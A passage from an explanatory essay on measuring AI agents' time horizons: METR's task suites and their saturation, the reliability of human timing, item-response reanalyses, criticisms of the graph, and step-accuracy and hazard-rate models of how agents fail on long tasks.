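The new suite soon became too easy as well. The upper bound of Opus 4.6's confidence interval was more than five times its estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra attributes the interval's width to the model having nearly saturated the benchmark. Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires some tasks that it mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. Opus 4.6 mostly failed only a few tasks. When a bootstrap sample left some of those out, there was little data to constrain the curve at the long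 end, and the estimated horizon could become very large. The lower bound was less of a problem because the suite had plenty of shorter tasks.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Above 16 hours, a higher measurement might mean that the model is better, or only that the suite lacks tasks difficult enough for it to fail.

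### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published an update of METR's measurements on 20 November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The gains continued on tasks whose answers a program can check, but models remained weaker on tasks that require judgement, which also pose separate scoring problems.

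Newsroom America gives the doubling time of METR's original plot as four months, but the figure in the 2025 paper was seven. Four months (about 120 days) is between Time Horizon 1.1's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it describes the recent pace better than the original trend.

If the horizon doubles every four months, the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February would grow to 167 hours, or one month of work, in about 15 months. That would be around the middle of 2027, about two years before the central estimate in the 2025 paper. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that an hour on newer tasks equals an hour on the old ones. The second assumption can fail even after a modest revision of the tasks, as GPT-5's measured horizon showed when it rose 55% in January.

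Measuring horizons well beyond 16 hours requires tasks that take people considerably longer than that, and timing people on such tasks is very expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is more human time than Kwa and colleagues used for their entire suite, even if every attempt succeeds. If about half the attempts failed, as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, timing two successes per task could take almost twice as many attempts.

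METR had little human timing data for long tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The November update therefore combines human timing with estimates of difficulty. Newsroom America describes the update's new tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the earlier ones.

An estimate of this kind need not be much less accurate than a measurement. Before November, METR had compared the two on tasks whose length a researcher had estimated before people completed them. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the average human time, which was taken as the true length. Single timed attempts were not much more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about three, because people's times vary so much. Averaging attempts reduces the error, because the variance of the average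 log time is inversely proportional to the number of attempts. By METR's figures, averaging two successful attempts would reduce the factor to about two.

For a task with a listed length of 32 hours, the true length would then probably lie in one of these ranges:

| Basis for the 32 hours | Likely range (80%) |
|---|---|
| A researcher's estimate | 8 to 128 hours |
| One successful timed attempt | About 11 to 96 hours |
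| Two successful timed attempts | About 16 to 64 hours |

At the essay's prices, one timed attempt costs roughly $10,000 and narrows the range only a little. Spending the same money on writing more tasks and estimating their lengths could well give a more accurate horizon, since errors on individual tasks partly cancel out across a large suite. But if researchers tend to overestimate how long very long tasks take, adding tasks will not correct that bias. METR could check its estimates only on tasks that somebody had managed to finish. Nobody knows whether the factor of four also holds for a task of 60 or 100 hours.

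Researchers could also drop human times for the hardest tasks and infer difficulty from which agents pass them. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, uses exam results in this way to estimate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people who answer them. Kwa and colleagues based their curve on it but chose to keep human time as the measure of difficulty. Inferring difficulty from agents' results costs little and can rank both tasks and agents, but it doesn't express difficulty in hours. Converting the ranking into hours would mean assuming that the relation METR observed on shorter tasks, between human time and difficulty for agents, also holds for tasks that nobody has timed.

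## How well human time predicts difficulty for agents

Expressing an agent's ability in human hours makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents, which isn't guaranteed. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand takes many minutes, but a computer does it instantly. On METR's software tasks, those that take people longer are generally harder for agents, but with a lot of scatter. For instance, among tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the ones it always passed take people about as long as the ones it always failed.

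Drew Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models and 228 tasks in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data. They calculated that all of a model's runs on one task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time if a curve like METR's gave the true chance of success and the runs were independent. In the data, this happened 83% of the time. A model's results on a given task are therefore more consistent than the curve predicts, and human time doesn't fully determine whether the model succeeds or fails.

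Human time still helps predict how difficult a task is for agents. Nguyen and Fithian rate it as a strong predictor on METR's suite overall, using a benchmark of half the variance in difficulty between tasks. A predictor can meet that benchmark and leave nearly half the variance unexplained. Some of the unexplained variance comes from error in the human times, and the rest comes from real differences between what people and models find hard.

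### Estimating difficulty separately from time

METR's curve treats two tasks with the same human time as equally difficult. Item-response theory drops this assumption. With the AI models as exam candidates and the tasks as questions, it chooses the abilities and difficulties that make the observed pattern of passes and failures most probable. A task that even strong models fail gets a high difficulty. The chance *p* of a pass depends on both values:

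log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = α − βθ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α is the AI model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is a slope that all the AI models share. Nguyen and Fithian then relate difficulty to the human time *t*:

θ = *f*(log₂ *t*) + a deviation for the task's family + a deviation for the task itself

The function *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made by joining cubic pieces, constrained never to fall as *t* rises. METR's method amounts to making *f* a straight line and leaving out the deviations. The model also allows for correlation between repeated runs, so eight identical results on one task count for less than eight independent results.

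To check whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they fitted the curves on four fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had held out every family once. The more flexible version beat the straight-line version on all twelve accuracy measures they tried, but for most individual AI models the difference was too small to be sure of.

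The spline is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. This mostly affects the estimates for older models. Six models from around the time of GPT-4 have horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their revised estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline give almost the same horizon.

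Nobody knows whether the relation between human time and difficulty is also flat beyond 30 hours, where METR's tasks ended, and a straight-line fit cannot show it. If the relation is flat there, a small improvement in ability would produce a huge jump in the measured horizon, whereas a steep relation would make real progress look like a slowdown.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their own spline did. This is probably because METR's fit uses a model's results on every task, so one flat stretch has little influence on it. METR's chart therefore seems to record ability on this set of tasks well, but the minutes and hours on its vertical axis are less certain because they depend on the shape of *f*.

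Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a horizon to mean what it appears to mean: (1) the tasks represent real work, (2) a single ability and a single difficulty describe the results well, (3) human time is accurate and has the same meaning for every task, (4) human time predicts difficulty, and (5) it does so in the same way for short and long tasks. They test the last two conditions and assume the first three.

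### How far the estimates move

In March 2026, METR published its own analysis of how much the horizons depend on choices in the calculation. The analysis focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, the model most affected by the shortage of hard tasks.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (published estimate) | 11 h 59 min |
| Shorten every task above 8 hours to 8 hours | About 10 to 11 h |
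| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 h |
| Use one slope for all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the third row, the model has better results but a shorter 50% horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 80% horizon almost doubles while the 50% horizon shrinks by a quarter. Using one slope for all models reduces this problem, and it also gave the best predictions for task families that METR had held back. On that evidence, 8 hours 20 minutes is a better estimate than 12 hours.

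About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Opus 4.6 passed four of the RE-Bench tasks in 86–100% of its runs, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed them in 0–50%. Training on the public tasks would explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not done so, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimization problems like those in RE-Bench. METR concludes that a handful of tasks can change a model's result this much. That is probably right, and it is a reason to be cautious about the result.

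Errors in the human times probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since some are at the top of the list because a slow worker timed them or a researcher guessed too high. METR estimated the effect on the horizon by adding more random error to the task lengths, recording how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. The adjustment is rough, because adding about as much error as the data already contain left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others.

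The lowest figure in the table is almost equal to the lower bound of METR's 95% confidence interval. METR still considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices, and calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty.

The 80% horizon is even harder to pin down. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) applies item-response theory to the same data and distinguishes two meanings of an 80% success rate. It can be the chance of passing a task of average difficulty for its length, or the chance of passing a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, on a task of average difficulty. If half the tasks of that length are harder, dividing the odds by eight, and half are easier, multiplying them by eight, the model passes 33% of the harder tasks and 97% of the easier ones,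 or 65% overall. At 50%, the harder and easier tasks offset each other, so both meanings give the same rate.

Moss first argued that METR had calculated 80% horizons for tasks of average difficulty rather than for random tasks, and so overstated them about tenfold. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's curve passes through the results for all tasks of each length and so already reflects most of the spread in difficulty. Moss withdrew that description of METR's method, but their estimates still differed widely. For one recent AI model, Moss's method gave 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a random task, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a statistical model similar to Moss's and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's figure for a random task was so low because he had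 combined timed tasks with tasks whose lengths were guesses, which makes difficulty seem to vary more than it does.

Growth rates are much more stable. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. These results account for random error, but if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

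### Other kinds of work

All of these checks use METR's software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to nine existing benchmarks with some information about human times. On competition mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models of the time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most. These were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind.

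Part of that gap may come from poor mouse control. The paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75% of the examined failures to inaccurate clicks. But models also did badly on the other benchmark, WebArena, which can supply the page's underlying text. The size of the gap is uncertain, because for many benchmarks METR had only an overall score and had to assume that success rates fell with task length as steeply as on its own suite.

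METR also excluded benchmarks from its main results if human time predicted difficulty too weakly, meaning that for most models the odds of failure rose by less than 28% with each doubling of task length. On METR's own suite, the odds rise by about 80% per doubling.

Video length only weakly predicted whether models answered questions about the video correctly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of what the model can do. To test whether irrelevant footage was hiding the true relation, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant segments. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, which was consistent with no effect.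 Questions about long videos may not require more reasoning than questions about short ones.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no significant correlation with the success of OpenAI's o1, even though price should roughly reflect how long the job takes an engineer. Kwa later wrote in a note for METR that he still didn't know why.

Video length and price are only stand-ins for human time, so neither example quite shows that human time itself fails to predict difficulty. Someone with a video player can skip to the relevant scene, and a client may pay more for an urgent job than a long one. Benchmarks that estimate human time directly provide better counterexamples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict the results of GPT-4 Turbo well but those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro only weakly, although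 the sample was small. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This result is a more serious problem for applying horizons to the whole economy, because it concerns ordinary jobs.

### Criticisms of the graph and METR's replies

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (2026) is the harshest published criticism, arguing that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) objects mainly to the small number of tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the method may understate the models' abilities. METR did not comment on Witkin's essay before it appeared, but Kwa's January 2026 note answers many of the same points.

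| Criticism | METR's position or evidence | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A few contractors, many from METR's own network and paid by the hour, set the human times (Witkin) | Top engineers would be faster; consistency matters most | Absolute values, and the trend if the error grows with task length |
| Models may have trained on public tasks (Witkin) | Leaving those tasks out usually changes horizons by 5–10% | Mainly the estimate for Opus 4.6 |
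| Only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025 (shash42) | The suite had become too small for strong models; METR enlarged it in January 2026 | Comparisons between similar models, and recent growth |
| People fail too, so a fixed 50% standard makes agents look worse than they are (*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*) | Many human attempts failed for irrelevant reasons | Absolute values |
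| Real work is messier than the tasks (Witkin, Naam) | METR agrees | Absolute values for real jobs, and perhaps the trend |

Absolute horizon values are the least reliable. METR paid its HCAST contractors $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so Witkin argues that most contractors earned more by working slowly. Nobody has measured how much this lengthened the times. METR's own maintainers, who knew the code, worked much faster, which is stronger evidence that a horizon is a poor indicator of how long an expert would take.

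Witkin also quotes METR, which watched recordings of 50 attempts and observed that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If instructions vary in length between tasks, they change the human time without changing the difficulty, which may help explain the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian did not test this explanation.

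The gap is widest for work inside companies. Naam extrapolates METR's scale to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 177 times Google's, which puts those internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The exact ratios deserve little weight, but even if they were ten times too large, the difference would still be more than tenfold. A horizon is best read as the time a newcomer would need on tasks like METR's, accurate to perhaps a factor of two. It can't be reliably converted into hours of staff time saved.

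**The ranking of models** is reliable when their horizons are far apart, because errors that all the models share largely cancel out when comparing them. But small differences mean little. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Opus 4.6's horizon drops 40% without the public tasks, which shows that even a larger lead can depend on a few tasks.

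**The trend** is what Kwa defends most firmly, and he has good reason to. If every human time were ten times too long, all horizons would shrink by a factor of ten and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin's better objection is that the error probably grows with the length of the task. An expert can save little on a one-minute job but may save most of a day on a long one. Suppose the expert's time is *ct*^γ, where *t* is the recorded time and γ is less than 1. Then

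log(expert horizon) = log *c* + γ log(recorded horizon)

and the doubling time is 1/γ times as long as it appeared. If experts match contractors on the shortest tasks and are ten times faster on tasks 10,000 times as long, γ is 1 − log 10 / log 10,000 = 0.75. A doubling time of seven months becomes a little over nine. Witkin is right that this would slow the trend, but nine months is still rapid growth. Kwa makes the same point when he says that, over a 10,000-fold range of task lengths, errors that grow with length can't change the doubling time much.

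This protection is weaker over a shorter range. Suppose the best horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 12, but the longest tasks are half as long as listed, so it really rises only to 6. Then γ is log 6 / log 12 = 0.72, and an apparent doubling time of four months is really about five and a half. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this concern about the acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. ErnestScribbler points out, however, that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, in which case the recorded times for those tasks are too short and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

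The exponential growth in time horizons does not depend on METR's choice of curve. Commenters replying to shash42 pointed out that many other curves fit the success rates and still give exponential growth, and Moss's different method gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The evidence for any particular future date is much weaker, because Moss also found that the data could not distinguish steady exponential growth from growth that accelerates or levels off. The horizon would reach 125 years, a threshold from one forecast of automated coding, in July 2032 if growth stays steady, but in December 2029 under one accelerating curve that fits the past equally well.

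METR's results from other domains also support the trend, since none of them showed growth clearly slower than exponential. In a comment at Transformer, which published his essay, Witkin replied that these benchmarks have the same faults: the human times are guesses, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on them. He is right that the results are not independent confirmation, though it would be odd for the same faults to produce steady growth in every field.

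The little evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks suggests that time horizons are growing more slowly. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is too little to establish a trend, but the slowest-growing series in METR's comparison was also the only one that didn't come from a benchmark. It tracked the performance of Tesla's self-driving software, which doubled about every 20 months.

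## Step count and the accumulation of errors

The time a task takes a person explains only part of what makes it hard for an agent, so researchers have also tried counting steps. If every step carries some risk of a mistake, an agent has more chances to fail on a longer task, and probability theory gives a formula for how fast its success rate should fall. The formula rests on strong assumptions, and experiments since 2025 have found exceptions to all of them.

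### The formula and its assumptions

Let *p* be the step accuracy, the probability that an agent carries out a single step correctly. Suppose that *p* is the same at every step, that the outcome of one step has no effect on the others, and that the agent never repairs a mistake, so a single wrong step ruins the task. The probability of completing *t* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *p*^*t*. The horizon *H* is the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*. Setting *p*^*H* = *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives

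*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

The table lists the first whole step at which success drops below 50% or 80%.

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 3 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 23 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 224 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 2,232 steps |

When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from this. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks like slowing progress on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task an agent can finish. An exponentially growing horizon like METR's therefore needs only smaller and smaller gains in step accuracy. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk but drew the opposite conclusion, under the heading "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Which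 conclusion holds depends on how close to 1 the step accuracy can get and whether it stays there during a long task.

The formula underestimates the completion rate when mistakes are concentrated in some tasks. Suppose an agent's step accuracy is 100% on half its tasks and 98% on the other half. Its average is 99%, but it completes 62% of 69-step tasks, rather than the 50% the formula gives, because all its mistakes fall in the same half.

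The ability to repair a mistake matters even more, as Wang, Wen and colleagues show with a model that uses invented numbers. Their agent has a 3% chance of introducing an error at each step, and each step that an error remains uncorrected has a 5% chance of making it an irreversible failure. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never corrects an error, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing one.

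If step accuracy varies during a run, *p*^*t* becomes a product:

Probability of surviving *t* steps = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ)

Here λ is the hazard rate, the chance of failing at a step given no failure so far. The simple formula is the special case in which every λ equals 1 − *p*. Much of the research on long runs is about whether λ stays constant, and why it might not.

### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

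Sinha and colleagues built their running-sum task to measure step accuracy with as few other demands on the model as possible. The prompt lists 100 words with values between −99 and 99, and every turn names the words whose values to add next, so the model needs neither its own knowledge nor a plan.

In their first experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each turn added one word, and the models had to answer without writing out any working. All except the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, that corresponds to an average step accuracy of at most 95.5%.

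Larger models in each family stayed accurate for much longer, although the task needed no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a value or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers supplied directly, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

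The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues score each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so a model that correctly adds 5 to a wrong total gets full credit. The decline therefore means that the models made new mistakes more often later in a run, which contradicts the assumption of constant accuracy.

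### Self-conditioning

The decline might have occurred because a longer conversation made each turn harder, whatever the text contained, or because the model's own mistakes in that conversation led it to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

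Both effects were real. With a completely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Very large models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect under this condition. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the proportion of injected errors rose, even in the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its input, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

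The effect disappeared in thinking models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long private chain of reasoning before each answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task over plausible continuation, and because the harness removes earlier reasoning from the history, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Deleting all but the most recent turns did help, since a running sum needs only the latest total, but few real tasks would allow this. A programmer, for example, may need information from hours earlier.

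The effect of self-conditioning on agents doing realistic work is less clear. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for runs in which the agent repeated earlier mistakes until the run collapsed. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) seemed to fit this pattern. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do, so these figures are best treated as upper estimates of self-conditioning.

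Comparing runs of the same model on the same task removes some of this ambiguity. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, did this with about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. For each task, Lee defined the standard tools as the ones used in more than half of all successful runs. After a call to a non-standard tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be non-standard. Across the cases where a model both succeeded and failed at the same task, successful and failed runs used the standard tools about equally in the first half, and the difference became statistically significant only three quarters of the way through.

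Lee concludes that deviations cause further deviations. This fits self-conditioning, but calls to the same tool often cluster for ordinary reasons. An agent that opens an unusual application will probably make several calls to it in a row, whether or not opening it was a mistake. Errors can also cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a coding agent running on GPT-4 whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The agent probably failed more often on files that were harder to edit. The injected errors in the running-sum task remain the best evidence for self-conditioning because the experimenters chose where to put them.

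### Old mistakes carried forward

An agent can also fail late in a run without making any new mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. Its tasks included numbering each record, adding two integers and flagging any record whose code had appeared before. Around step 100 of some runs, Serval added 10 to the record number in the model's previous answer. In all 20 of these runs, the model continued from the altered number, so every later number was wrong even though the model added 1 correctly each time. When each message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps.

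This kind of failure is common in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-turn data analysis, and its error analysis separates turns that are wrong in themselves from turns that are locally correct but start from a wrong earlier result. Failures specific to long interactions made up 52% of errors for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 69% for Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, and the largest group of these failures was errors inherited from earlier turns. Thinking models may be immune to self-conditioning, but they can still build on a wrong number when nothing indicates that it is wrong.

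Serval also measured how often the model made new errors without interference. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Its rate of new errors in copying codes and adding integers stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step. For flagging duplicates, the rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model therefore had at least three different step accuracies in a single run, and only its accuracy at flagging duplicates clearly fell.

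Part of the increase came from the design, because a record can only repeat one from 300 steps earlier once 300 steps have passed. For repeats 5 or 40 steps apart, the model's miss rate was no higher in the second half than in the first. However, it wrongly flagged 39 of 3,740 new records as duplicates in the second half, compared with 1 of 3,860 in the first. An overall success rate would not have shown these differences. As Serval points out, a survival curve falls steadily whether the error rate is constant or rising, so researchers have to look at the hazard itself.

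### How steps are packed into turns

If steps were interchangeable, as the formula assumes, it wouldn't matter whether an agent did 100 of them in one turn or in 100 turns. Sinha and colleagues tested this by keeping the total number of steps fixed and varying how many words each turn contained. Qwen3-32B did worse when the work was spread over many short turns. Gemma3-12B did best with very short or very long turns and badly in between. Which of two tasks is harder can therefore depend on the model, even when both tasks have the same number of steps.

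Longer sequences of actions are also harder to learn from. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found that lengthening them made training unstable even when the decisions were no harder, partly because it became difficult to tell which earlier actions had led to success. Letting the agent take larger actions, each covering several steps, made training more stable. It also meant that each task took fewer actions, although the goal stayed the same.

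The most widely quoted results from the running-sum task are for a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words that each model could add up in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without any written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond about six. Thinking models did far better:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied steps per mistake |
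|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2,176 | 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 432 | 1,940 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 384 | 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 120 | 540 |

The last column applies the formula to the scores, so it is only as accurate as the formula's assumptions. Sinha and colleagues used between 20 and 50 samples for each of these models, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful. All four models date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 perform. The scores also use an 80% threshold, while the 15 turns for Qwen3-32B use a 50% threshold, so comparing them directly would understate the gap.

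Sinha and colleagues argue that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real agents choose among many possible actions, several plans may be correct, and the number of steps and the accuracy of each can depend on the plan. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure of task accuracy gives no credit for correcting a mistake, and that a future model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel, which would make the single-turn score meaningless as a measure of length. They repeated the single-turn test with multiplication of 2×2 matrices, which is thought not to allow this shortcut, and got similar results.

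### From steps to human minutes

Few real tasks come with an agreed list of steps, but METR has human times for all of its tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to these times. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h*, then

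Probability of success on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and *h* is the agent's half-life, measured in human time, which is the same as METR's 50% time horizon. Under this formula, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Any other horizon follows from the half-life. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best model METR had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data. Overall, his curves fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curves did, with one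 adjustable number per model instead of two.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but METR's data put them above 20%.

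The assumption of a constant hazard rate fits later models less well. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, its 80% horizon would be nearly four hours, but METR estimated it at a little over one.

By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's reanalysis of METR's data, which used the Weibull distribution:

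Probability of success = exp(−(*t*/*c*)^*k*)

The constant *c* sets the scale, and *k* determines how the hazard changes. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but *k* hardly changed from one generation to the next.

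The choice between these curves matters most at high success rates. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, they imply the following:

| Success rate required | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

On tasks longer than 10 hours, the Weibull curve instead predicts the higher success rate. At 20 hours, it gives 35% and the constant-hazard model gives 25%. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. None of these extrapolations is reliable enough for estimating which tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time.

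### A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks

METR's data record whether an agent succeeded on many separate tasks of different lengths. The survival curve comes from comparing those tasks with each other, not from following an agent through the hours of a single task. If tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, the curve can show a falling hazard even when the hazard within each task is constant. The distinction matters for long projects because, if the hazard did fall during a task, an agent that had survived the first few hours would be increasingly likely to finish.

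Suppose that, at every length, half of the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 50% of the time on the hard ones and 93% on the easy ones, which averages 72%. On two-hour tasks, the rates are 25% and 87%, which averages 56%. Reading the averages as a survival curve, one would conclude that 72% of runs survive the first hour and that 56/72, or 78%, of the survivors get through the second. The apparent improvement continues:

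| Task length | Success rate | Apparent chance of surviving the latest hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 56% | 78% |
| 3 hours | 47% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 41% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 37% | 90% |

Each task's hazard is constant, so the agent hasn't become more reliable. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the easy half. Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s. Ord raised it in a footnote to his first paper but doesn't discuss it in his later essay.

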